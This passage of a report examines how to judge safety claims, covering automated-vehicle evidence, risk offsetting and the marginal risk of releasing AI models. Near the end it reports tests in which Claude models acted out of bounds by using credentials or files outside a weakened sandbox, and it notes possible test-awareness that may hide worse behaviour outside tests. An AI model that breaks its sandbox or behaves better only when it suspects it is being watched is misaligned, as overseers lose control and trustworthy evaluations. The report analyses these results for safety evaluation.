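The zero-event formula leaves out what engineers know about a system before it starts driving. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge by starting with a degree of belief, called a prior, and updating it with new evidence. The usual method requires a probability for every possible crash rate, which is very hard to justify when crashes are so rare. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a few beliefs that engineers can defend, and it uses whichever prior gives the worst result among all those that fit these beliefs.

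Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give an example with engineers who are 90% confident, before road testing, that their car has a death rate 100 times lower than human drivers'. In the worst case, the car only just meets that goal if the engineers are right, and is only just worse than human drivers if they are wrong. To be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as human drivers, the odds must reach 19 to 1:

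[θ ÷ (1 − θ)] × e^((p − ε)n) ≥ 19

Here θ is the prior confidence, p the human death rate, ε the engineers' goal and n the number of miles without a death. The car needs 69 million miles if θ is 90% and 476 million if θ is 10%, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

Now suppose that the car completes the 69 million miles and the company replaces its software. How far the new version must drive without a death depends on how confident the engineers are that it is no worse than the old one:

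| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |
| 50% | about 300 million |

The first three results come from Zhao and colleagues, and the last follows from their formula. Even at 80% confidence, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the engineers were 90% sure that the old version met a very ambitious goal but know only that the new one is probably no worse. In the worst case, there is a 20% chance that the new version falls just short of human drivers, and only miles driven by that version can reduce the doubt.

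Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, developed the method for assessing claims that a new system is no worse than the old one, and cite the French "at least equivalent" rule as an example. They also warn that an assessor who is certain of such a claim would be too optimistic in using everything known about the old system as the prior for the new one, even though this seems cautious. If the old system might have been terrible, the prior carries that possibility over to the new one, and a few clean tests would rule it out. But the new system could be an improvement and still be mediocre, and a mediocre system can pass many more tests before its faults appear.

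Littlewood and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that could justify 99% confidence. The new system may be the old one with an extra safety check, engineers may have fixed a known fault, or formal analysis of both programs may show that the new one fails less often. To support the original belief in the car's safety, Zhao and colleagues point to simple safety subsystems that can stop the car if the main software fails, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods.

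Each of these can go wrong. A bug fix can introduce another bug, and a component can meet a specification that is itself wrong. The best-known case involves a new environment. Engineers reused Ariane 4's inertial platform, which measured the rocket's motion, in Ariane 5 and believed that conditions would be no more demanding. The conditions were more demanding, and the first Ariane 5 was lost in 1996.

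Littlewood and colleagues knew of no real case of anyone putting a number on such a belief. That is a serious weakness, because lowering the confidence from 99% to 80% raises the required distance ninefold. The method is most useful for checking how confident someone must be for their claim to hold. For example, an operator who wants to reuse an old version's record with only 19 million new miles has to justify being 99% confident.

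Deaths also remove the advantage of a strong prior. With 43 deaths, the classical method supports a limit 20% below the human rate after 5 billion miles, but the conservative method needs 79 billion miles to support the same limit. The engineers were confident only that the car would be 100 times safer, and the deaths are evidence against that.

### Using other events to predict deaths

Minor crashes, near-misses and simulated crashes provide data much sooner. Kalra and Paddock's zero-event distance is only 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. To get from these events to deaths, we need a second number:

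deaths per mile = events per mile × deaths per event

In Kalra and Paddock's figures, human drivers have one death for every 71 reported injuries. Suppose a fleet of automated cars has 80% fewer injuries per mile. If it has one death for every 14 injuries, it still kills as many people per mile as human drivers do. To rule this out from its own record, the fleet would need about 42 injuries without a death. At its lower injury rate, that would take about 275 million miles, the same as before. Counting injuries therefore reduces the miles needed only if other evidence, such as data on impact speeds, shows that the fleet's injuries are no more likely to be fatal than human drivers' injuries.

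Near-misses need a similarly stable link to crashes. A log of emergency braking can miss the worst failures, because a car that doesn't detect a pedestrian doesn't brake for one. Disengagements, in which a human test driver takes over, also depend on the driver. If drivers learn to trust the car and intervene less, the count falls even though the car hasn't improved. Zhao, Robu and colleagues studied the trend in 51 months of Waymo's disengagements in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). In 2020 they concluded that forecasts from such trends are valuable for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

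Simulation offers by far the most miles. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles and driven about 20 million on roads. For simulated miles to predict deaths, the simulation must include dangerous situations in realistic proportions, including the causes of fatal crashes, and its sensors and other road users must behave as real ones do. If it never includes a stop sign with a sticker on it, for example, the simulated miles are no evidence about how the vehicle handles one. It is more defensible to use failure-free simulations to strengthen the prior belief, as Zhao and colleagues do, and then test that belief on the road.

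### What a software update does to the evidence

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is strict about updates. Test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and each version needs some road testing of its own. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year and gets new software every month, so each version drives about 17 million miles. If nobody dies in those miles, that rules out only death rates above 18 per 100 million miles, which is 16 times the human rate. Injury crashes are more informative. At the rate of Waymo's cars, the fleet would have about 11 a month, so a version that doubled the rate would probably stand out.

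Ignoring the miles driven before an update is too strict if the update only changes the colour of an icon on the passengers' screen. French law requires a new safety demonstration after a "substantial modification", which STRMTG's guide, quoting the transport code, defines as any change that alters the safety assessment. The definition is sensible but somewhat circular, because a company has to assess an update's effect on safety to know whether it needs a new demonstration.

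Carrying evidence forward also becomes riskier with every update. If engineers are 99% confident that each monthly version is no worse than the one before, then after a year they can count on only about 88% confidence that the latest version is no worse than the first.

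## When a lower risk in one place offsets a higher risk in another

Offsetting means accepting a higher risk from one hazard, or to one group, because another risk falls. A city that knew every crash rate exactly would still have to decide whether a gain for some people can make up for a loss to others. A claim that a system is safer "overall" usually allows some offsetting but rarely states how much.

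Total risk is a weighted sum:

R = Σ (wᵢⱼ × rᵢⱼ)

Here rᵢⱼ is the expected harm from hazard i to group j, and wᵢⱼ is the weight of that harm in the total. R falls whenever the weighted decreases add up to more than the weighted increases, even if one of the increases is steep. For example, suppose a city replaces its cars with automated ones:

| Deaths per year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Occupants | 6 | 3 |
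| Pedestrians | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 7 |

If a change cuts occupant deaths from 6 to 3 but raises pedestrian deaths from 2 to 4, total deaths fall from 8 to 7. This total gives every death the same weight. If a pedestrian's death counts v times as much as an occupant's, the weighted total goes from 6 + 2v to 3 + 4v, so it rises if v is above 1.5.

The total also doesn't show how the risk is spread among individuals. Suppose the city has a million residents who all walk equally often, and half of them also travel by car. The yearly risk of death falls from 14 to 10 in a million for those who use cars, but doubles from 2 to 4 in a million for those who don't. If car travel were spread equally among all residents, everyone's risk would fall from 8 to 7 in a million. A cap on individual risk such as minimum endogenous mortality would not prevent the doubling, because 4 in a million is still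 below its limit of 10 in a million.

### The French limits on compensation

STRMTG's 2022 guide for metros and tramways allows a project to compensate for a weakness in one part of a system with a gain in another, or to make the weakness acceptable through operating or maintenance rules. For example, a tram that takes longer to stop could have a better obstacle detector or a lower speed limit. The project has to justify the exchange.

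The guide forbids using gains on individual accidents, such as trams hitting pedestrians, to make up for a shortfall on collective ones, such as derailments and fires. STRMTG's reasons are that collective accidents are more severe and can attract heavy media coverage.

Uncertainty is another good reason to be cautious about such offsets. Suppose a cheaper tunnel design adds the risk of a fire that kills 100 people once a century, or 1 death a year on average, while better platforms prevent 2 deaths a year. The exchange appears to save 1 life a year, but if such fires actually happen once every 25 years, they add 4 deaths a year and total deaths rise by 2 a year. The operator can check the platform estimate within a few years, but not the fire estimate.

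The guide does not explicitly forbid the reverse trade, in which a project accepts more individual accidents in return for fewer derailments. It also sorts accidents by type rather than by victim, so it doesn't specifically protect pedestrians. For example, a tramway that traps fewer passengers in its doors but hits more people on the street is trading one individual risk for another.

The guide also limits offsetting by not counting safety gains from drivers who switch to the tram. Suppose comparable tramways kill 2 people a year, and a new one would prevent 5 road deaths by attracting drivers. If those 5 counted, the new tramway could kill 7 people a year and still be "at least equivalent". STRMTG warns that this would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. The rule can exclude a tramway that falls slightly short of its reference, even though it may still make the city safer. But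 a city can count the prevented road deaths when it decides whether to build a tramway, and still require the tramway itself to be as safe as comparable ones.

In its 2025 guide for automated road transport, STRMTG again allows compensation between parts of a system and excludes safety gains from people switching modes of transport. The guide has no rule against offsetting a higher risk of collective accidents with a lower risk of individual ones, either in its definition of "overall" or in its later chapters. The closest passage allows projects that cannot sufficiently control one kind of accident to make trade-offs across several kinds, but they must take into account how acceptable certain events are to society. The extra margin on numerical objectives also partly reflects public sensitivity to accidents in collective transport. An assessor could use these passages to reject a shuttle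 with a higher fire risk and fewer minor collisions, but the guide does not require the assessor to do so.

### Three designs for a rule

A regulator can forbid any hazard from getting worse, allow offsetting within limits, or look only at the total. The table applies these designs to four invented tramway projects, with the 2022 French guide as the example of limits:

| Change in expected deaths per year | No hazard may get worse | Offsetting within the French limits | Only the total counts |
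|---|---|---|---|
| Derailments 0.5 → 1, pedestrians hit 5 → 3 | Reject | Reject | Allow |
| Passengers trapped in doors 1 → 2, pedestrians hit 5 → 3 | Reject | Allow if justified | Allow |
| Pedestrians hit 5 → 6, road deaths prevented by drivers switching to the tram: 3 | Reject | Reject | Allow if the total includes road deaths |
| Derailments unchanged, pedestrians hit 5 → 4.9 | Allow | Allow | Allow |

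A rule that no hazard may get worse allows the last project, which prevents one death every ten years, and forbids the first, which prevents three deaths every two years. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to decide how many pedestrians' lives are worth one derailment.

Such a ban becomes stricter as engineers divide the hazards more finely. If "collision" is a single hazard, a tram that hits fewer cars and more cyclists can pass. If every combination of road user, weather and junction is a separate hazard, almost any change will make at least one of them worse. New technology also brings new hazards, so a literal ban would keep most of it out. The EU's rail method compares risks hazard by hazard but avoids this problem by letting a proposer control a new hazard with a recognised standard instead of showing that it is no worse than before.

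A rule based only on total risk avoids arguments about how to divide hazards, but its result depends entirely on the weights and on the estimates for rare disasters. It also lets a developer address the risks that are cheapest to fix and leave one group exposed.

### Koopman and Widen's criteria

Safety engineers and lawyers have made a similar case against relying on the total for automated cars. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, argue that a positive risk balance is necessary but not sufficient. They want an automated vehicle to meet six criteria at once:

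- a positive risk balance against human drivers in comparable conditions, with comparable vehicle safety features
- as little transfer of risk as possible, and no net transfer to disadvantaged or vulnerable groups
- almost no negligent driving, along with competent defensive driving
- conformity with the industry's own safety standards
- no unreasonable risk from any particular behaviour of the vehicle
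- attention to ethics and fairness, including transparency and accountability

Risk transfer occurs when total harm falls but a recognisable group suffers more than before. Koopman and Widen mention road workers, children, cyclists, people with limited mobility and people with darker skin. Risk can also move between generations of road users if people today face more danger so that developers can make later vehicles safer.

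Two of their hypothetical cases show how the objections differ. In one, total deaths fall by half, but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. The fleet has moved risk onto these children, unless human drivers already killed as many of them. In the other, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death occurs because an automated car rolled through a stop sign. Pedestrians as a group are much safer in this case, so the objection must be to how the cars drive.

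Koopman and Widen answer that the law judges a driver's conduct in each case. Someone who saves 1,000 lives gets no "coupon for one free homicide", and 40 years of perfect driving don't excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light. They want to hold computer drivers to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible. This is a strong argument for liability but a weaker one for keeping the cars off the road, because a court can make the manufacturer compensate the victim, and a regulator can order a software fix, while the fleet continues to prevent other deaths.

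American regulators already work roughly this way. Koopman and Widen note that recalls usually target a specific dangerous behaviour, such as Tesla's rolling stops, and that banning a vehicle over its general crash rate would be a dramatic change. A good overall record therefore does not protect a manufacturer from a recall.

They also warn against counting only the crashes that are the automated car's fault. A robotaxi that brakes without reason might be hit from behind twice as often as a human driver and never be legally at fault. They want both at-fault crashes and total crashes to be lower than for human drivers, which prevents a company from offsetting poor defensive driving with good legal conduct.

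Offsetting can also happen inside a single vehicle. Suppose the average car has 100 crashes over some distance, and a new car with automatic emergency braking has 80 when a person drives it. With the automated driver switched on, the new car has 90, which is 10% fewer than the average car but 12.5% more than the same car with a person driving. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy", because the benefit of emergency braking offsets the harm the automated driver does. They cite an analysis by the transport researcher Goodall in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11% more crashes with it on than off, after adjustments. Comparing the automated car with the same model driven manually reveals the subsidy, which a comparison with the national fleet hides.

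The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 also rejected some transfers of risk. *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021) quotes its recommendation that automated vehicles should not increase harm to their users or to other road users, compared with a benchmark "based on conventional driving" for these groups. The fleet with more pedestrian deaths would fail this test. Koopman and Widen read the recommendation as covering every category of road user. But the quoted sentence could also be read more weakly, with "other road users" as one group, so that fewer deaths among cyclists could offset more among pedestrians.

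Checking every group separately raises the chance of a false alarm. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for each of 20 independent groups, and each group's test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear worse off. Regulators can reduce this problem by choosing a few groups in advance and checking any warning against new data. For some groups the evidence is already good. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians, for example, gives no sign that its cars move risk from passengers to pedestrians in general.

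### What refusing a net reduction costs

The obvious reply is that more people die when a regulator refuses a net reduction in deaths. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which people may find unacceptable. If a regulator refuses it and nothing else changes, 900 more people die. They are harder to identify than a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, but their deaths are just as real. Kalra and Groves's argument for early deployment applies here too.

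The reply is weaker if the manufacturer can fix the problem. In the city with 8 deaths a year, suppose better pedestrian detection would bring pedestrian deaths back down to 2 and total deaths to 5. If the fix takes a year either way, allowing the fleet now is better, because 7 people die that year instead of 8. But if permission removes the pressure on the manufacturer and the fix takes three years, 21 people die over those years, compared with 18 if the city had waited a year for the fix. In this example, waiting saves lives if early permission would delay the fix by more than six months.

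A regulator can often avoid the choice by allowing the fleet on condition that the problem is fixed by a deadline, or by allowing it only on streets with few pedestrians. If neither is possible and pedestrians would permanently face a higher risk, the disagreement is about fairness. People who care only about the number of deaths should accept the fleet. Those who think pedestrians have a claim not to be put in more danger for someone else's benefit can reject it, but they have to accept the extra occupant deaths.

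### Setting one victim off against another

Rule 9 of *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), the German ethics commission's report to the transport ministry (BMVI), prohibits offsetting victims against one another when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved. A car may not swerve into a bystander to save its passengers, even if there are several of them.

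The commission cited a judgment by Germany's Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, which would have allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this treats them as mere instruments.

The commission made an exception for programming that minimises the number of victims while lowering everyone's risk equally. Because nobody knows in advance who will be in the accident, such programming is in everyone's interest, including those it later harms. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Its members could not fully agree on what a car should do when several people are already in imminent danger.

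Rule 9 is about unavoidable accidents, so it does not directly prohibit a fleet with more pedestrian deaths but fewer deaths overall. But the reasoning about vaccination helps distinguish fair from unfair offsetting. If everyone walks and rides equally often, everyone has a reason to accept the fleet in advance, whereas residents who never use cars have no such reason because they know from the start that it will raise their risk.

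Requiring the risk to fall "in equal measure" is probably too strict for a whole vehicle, because almost any safety feature helps some people more than others. Requiring only that nobody's risk increases would keep most of the commission's reasoning and be easier to meet.

Koopman and Widen suggest a simple rule for the car's software. Once it predicts that the car will hurt someone, it may choose only manoeuvres that endanger nobody else. They accept that the rule will sometimes cause more deaths than it prevents, but consider it defensible until people agree on something better.

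Ordinary driving is harder to regulate in this way, because a car that gives a cyclist more room has to drive closer to the vehicle on its other side. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) asked 1,807 Germans to position an automated car between two other road users. The middle of the lane gave the lowest chance of a collision, but on average participants placed the car closer to the vehicle with fewer people in it, even when they imagined themselves as passengers in the automated car. They accepted a slightly higher chance of a crash to make a crash with more victims less likely.

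The survey is only weak evidence of what people would accept on real roads. The participants risked nothing, every imagined collision killed everyone involved, and more than half of the original 4,104 respondents failed the questions that checked whether they understood the task. But it shows why a complete ban on offsetting is impractical for everyday driving, because even a programmer who keeps the car in the middle of the lane has decided how to divide the risk.

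### Early airbags

American regulators faced a case of offsetting with airbags in the 1990s. By mid-February 1997, airbags had saved an estimated 1,828 people and killed at least 61, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997). The dead were 38 children, 21 drivers and 2 adult passengers. NHTSA had called the problem a "serious dilemma" three months earlier, when it knew of 31 children's deaths.

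Overall, airbags had saved 30 people for each person they killed. Passenger airbags had saved 189 people and killed 40, a ratio of less than 5 to 1. Nearly all of the 40 were children. Most of the children were either not wearing seat belts or were babies in rear-facing seats, and were very close to the dashboard when the airbag inflated. The crashes were at relatively low speed, and often nobody else in the car was hurt.

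The same force that killed children also protected adults. Federal rules required cars to protect an unbelted dummy in a crash at up to 30 mph, and many models needed a powerful airbag to pass. In March 1997, NHTSA temporarily allowed a more lenient test so that manufacturers could quickly install weaker airbags. It estimated the effects of reducing their power by up to 35%, apparently over the lifetime of one model year's vehicles:

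| Group | Deaths that weaker airbags would prevent | People whom weaker airbags would fail to save |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 47 | – |
| Teenage and adult passengers | 4 to 22 with seat belts, and almost all of 7 who were too close to the airbag | 34 to 280 |
| Drivers | A large share of 25 who were too close to the airbag | 16 to 151 |

Adding these up gives a range from about 50 fewer deaths to more than 300 extra deaths. Carmakers thought NHTSA had greatly exaggerated the losses. A parents' group argued that the likely increase in adult deaths was unacceptable, because switches to turn airbags off and a higher speed threshold for inflation could protect children without that increase. NHTSA replied that its rules already allowed a higher threshold, and that weaker airbags were faster to introduce in many models.

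NHTSA wrote that protecting children from airbags would be justified even if more people died overall. The agency considered it unacceptable for a safety device to kill many people in crashes they would otherwise have survived without serious injury. It also gave more weight to young children because they depend on other people's decisions, whereas teenagers and adults could protect themselves by wearing a seat belt. It also feared that continued child deaths would turn the public against airbags and lead to more deaths in the long run.

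The last reason is still about the total, but over a longer period, while the other two are about who dies and how. A regulator that counted only the deaths in NHTSA's table could have rejected the change, since most of the range was negative. A strict ban on new hazards would have erred in the opposite direction by keeping airbags out of cars altogether.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000) reports that airbags had saved an estimated 5,303 people by March 2000, and that investigators had confirmed 158 deaths caused by airbags by April, 92 of them children's. The rate of such deaths was 66% lower in 1998 models than in 1996 and 1997 models over comparable periods. This was partly because airbags were weaker, but manufacturers had also moved some airbags further from the driver, and parents had moved children to the back seat. In cars with passenger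 airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70% in 1995 to about 90% in 1999.

A later NHTSA analysis of crashes up to 2004 found that children in the front seat were 45% less likely to die in a frontal crash with the redesigned airbags than with the first generation. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed airbag-related deaths up to January 2008, including 180 children.

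The 2000 rule required future airbags to be less dangerous to children and small women and to protect all occupants better in frontal crashes. Manufacturers could meet it with sensors that switch the airbag off when a child is in the seat, or with airbags that inflate gently enough not to injure someone sitting close. Manufacturers had to pass separate tests for each purpose, so better protection for adults could no longer offset a danger to children.

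## Marginal-risk claims for AI models

NHTSA could use crash records to estimate how many people airbags had saved and killed. AI companies have no comparable record for the disasters that worry them most, such as an attack with a biological weapon. Some therefore argue only that a new model would add little to the risk that already exists. The added risk is the model's marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

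Here "marginal" means "added", not "small". Suppose existing tools create a 10% chance of a disaster each decade, and a new model would raise it to 10.1%. The model's marginal risk is 0.1 percentage points, although the total risk is high. If the same model had come first and raised the chance from zero to 10.1%, all of that risk would have been marginal.

### A framework from the open-weight debate

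The idea took shape in the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their developers can't see how people use the copies and can't take them back. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extent to which such models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps:

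1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters that catch phishing emails whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, given that existing risk and those defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the new risk, perhaps with the help of AI.
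6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of different kinds of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Four gave no evidence of marginal risk. Researchers had shown, for example, that open models could provide accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but much of that information was already on the internet. An incomplete study can't show on its own that open models have made the world more dangerous, though Kapoor and colleagues stress that such a study isn't necessarily wrong.

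They also applied the framework to two threats themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They found a considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models could depict a specific person, required far less skill than Photoshop, and in many cases ran on a phone. The judgement about software flaws is based on the models of early 2024, so applying it to current models would require repeating the analysis.

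The framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet. A developer can therefore complete all six steps and still not know whether to release the model.

### Five things to compare a model with

The risk "without the release" depends on what people would use instead. Suppose that 20 out of 100 novices complete a hazardous planning task with a new open-weight model. These invented figures show how many would succeed with other tools:

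| What the novices would otherwise use | Successes per 100 | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| The internet with all AI tools blocked | 5 | 15 |
| Ordinary internet search, including AI summaries | 7 | 13 |
| A closed model with safeguards | 8 | 12 |
| The developer's own previous model | 12 | 8 |
| The best open-weight model already available | 19 | 1 |

The first row is a pre-AI baseline and shows what AI as a whole has changed. The last row is a post-AI baseline and shows what the developer could prevent by withholding this model, provided that would-be attackers know about the rival model and can run it. A comparison with a closed model helps in deciding how to release a model, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models' safeguards work.

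The choice of baseline has just as large an effect on real results. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 61% for Beam, the company's first open-weight model, on a test of practical knowledge about dangerous pathogens. A typical expert scores below 31% on questions from their own field, and the next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 60.7%. Beam was therefore at least 30 percentage points better than a typical expert but only 0.3 points better than a model that anyone could already download.

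Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", which it defines by comparison with similar open-weight models. It also considered other tests, and Beam ranked only eighth or eleventh of 13 models on several of them. The rating is reasonable as a claim about the risk Beam adds, but it doesn't mean that Beam contains little information about pathogens.

### How researchers measure uplift

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes "uplift" as the change in human capability or performance caused by access to AI. A model's test score doesn't measure how much the model helps a person, so researchers measure uplift by randomly dividing participants into two groups. One group gets baseline tools, usually the internet, and the other gets the same tools plus the model. Both groups attempt the same task, and ideally the graders don't know who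 had the model.

If 20% succeed with the model and 5% without it, the uplift is 15 percentage points, or a factor of 4. Some researchers instead report an odds ratio. They divide successes by failures in each group, then divide the first result by the second, which gives 4.75 here. All three figures describe the same outcome, but "4.75 times" sounds worse than "15 points", and readers can easily mistake it for a ratio of success rates.

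### Trials in the laboratory and at the computer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, who had very little laboratory experience, worked for eight weeks in 2025 on tasks that imitate the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, but only 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The organisers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, for the other 76.

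Only 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the interval includes a doubling of the success rate, though not a tripling. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. With so few successes, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

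Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group had a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks put the typical uplift at a factor of 1.4, but its interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Active Site's report on the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, takes the main result as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect", which is fair if "large" means a tripling.

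*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much bigger effect in a trial on computer-based tasks. In the trial, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On the pathogen test, novices scored 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts without AI scored 31%. About 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble with the models' safeguards.

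Zhang and colleagues describe the overall result as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. The ratio of their accuracy figures is about 3.4. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats the larger number as a ratio of accuracy. It also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

That conclusion is plausible, because a model can answer a question directly but can't do physical lab work. The two trials also differed in other ways, though. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned only the people who did the programming tasks. Ten others did the written tests, alternating between working with AI and without it, which means much of the evidence comes from those ten people.

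Bad advice may also explain part of the weak laboratory result. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined a task in which participants had to choose the right DNA pieces before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many had also requested wrong pieces. According to the laboratory notebooks, only 29 used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

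If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who choose well may also be better at the lab work. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that the 2025 models made. The 2025 trial is therefore weak evidence that a model released today provides low uplift.

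Reflection AI compared Beam with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available, instead of with the internet. Ten people without a scientific education spent five hours using Beam to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, and ten others did the same with Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, but nobody tested them. Beam's users scored 0.4 on average and Kimi K3's scored 6.6, but nine Beam users and eight Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, and without that person the group's average would have been 1.1.

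Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure what either model adds to a web search. The many zero scores limit how large the uplift on this task could be, but only loosely, because a group of ten is small. If one of the ten people scores above zero, the 95% confidence interval for the true share extends to about 45%.

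For cyberattacks, Reflection AI tested Beam working alone on hacking challenges. Such tests measure what a model can do by itself, not how much more damage a person could do with its help than with existing hacking tools.

### OpenAI's case for gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had examined what a skilled, well-funded attacker might get out of it. They tested a near-final version of the model and versions they had modified to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They compared these with three open-weight models from China (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model o3.

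| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Modified gpt-oss and o3, biology | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three |
| Modified gpt-oss and o3, cybersecurity | Worse on the hacking challenges, and neither could complete a larger simulated attack without hints |
| Modified gpt-oss and unmodified open-weight models, biology | Generally the most capable, and clearly ahead on one test |
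| Unmodified gpt-oss and unmodified open-weight models, biology | Another model at or near its score on most tests |

The argument for release uses two baselines. The first is o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. If even the modified gpt-oss was less capable than o3, it was presumably below that level too. The second baseline, used to assess marginal risk, is existing open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount to the biological capability already available from these models but wouldn't significantly advance it.

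The comparison with o3 supports a claim about capability more strongly than a claim about risk. OpenAI can monitor the people who use o3, block them or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this for downloaded copies of gpt-oss. An open model can therefore be more dangerous than a slightly more capable closed one.

Wallace and colleagues didn't modify the rival open-weight models in the same way as gpt-oss, so the comparison was uneven. They acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do at worst. The error is on the side of caution, because it makes gpt-oss look further ahead than it probably was. But the study doesn't show how far ahead, if at all, gpt-oss would be if attackers modified every model equally well. In tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the modified gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. SecureBio finished its analysis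 before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out.

The 2025 abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* ended by saying that the results had contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. In the version for the 2026 ICLR conference, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) wrote instead that the results had led them to believe "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". This claim is stronger, because the study measured test scores, not harm. The 2025 version listed this as a limitation, noting that other factors, such as how easy a model is to run or how often it makes things up, could affect marginal risk.

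### Comparing a model with its predecessors

Developers also compare new models with their own earlier ones. In November 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5.2 in a test environment whose barriers it had deliberately weakened. The test concerned the model's own conduct, not its usefulness to an attacker. Help Net Security (November 2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported how often each model used credentials or files from outside the environment:

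| Model | Scenarios in which it acted out of bounds | Mythos 5.2, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 6% lower |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 92% lower |

Mythos 5.2, at 3.1%, is therefore slightly better than one predecessor, at 3.3%, and far better than the other, at 39%. The smaller difference may be due to chance. Anthropic would need roughly 120,000 independent scenarios per model to have a good chance of detecting it, but only about 20 per model to detect the larger one.

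Both comparisons are legitimate. A company that already uses Mythos 5 can expect a large improvement if the test resembles its own work. A company that uses Opus 5.5 should expect almost none, and could see more incidents. If the test rates held in real use and the company gave the new model twice as much work, out-of-bounds actions would rise by 88%.

A comparison between models also assumes that they respond to testing in the same way. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. If that suspicion made it behave better, its rate of misbehavior outside tests could be higher than that of Opus 5.5.

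### Small additions can add up

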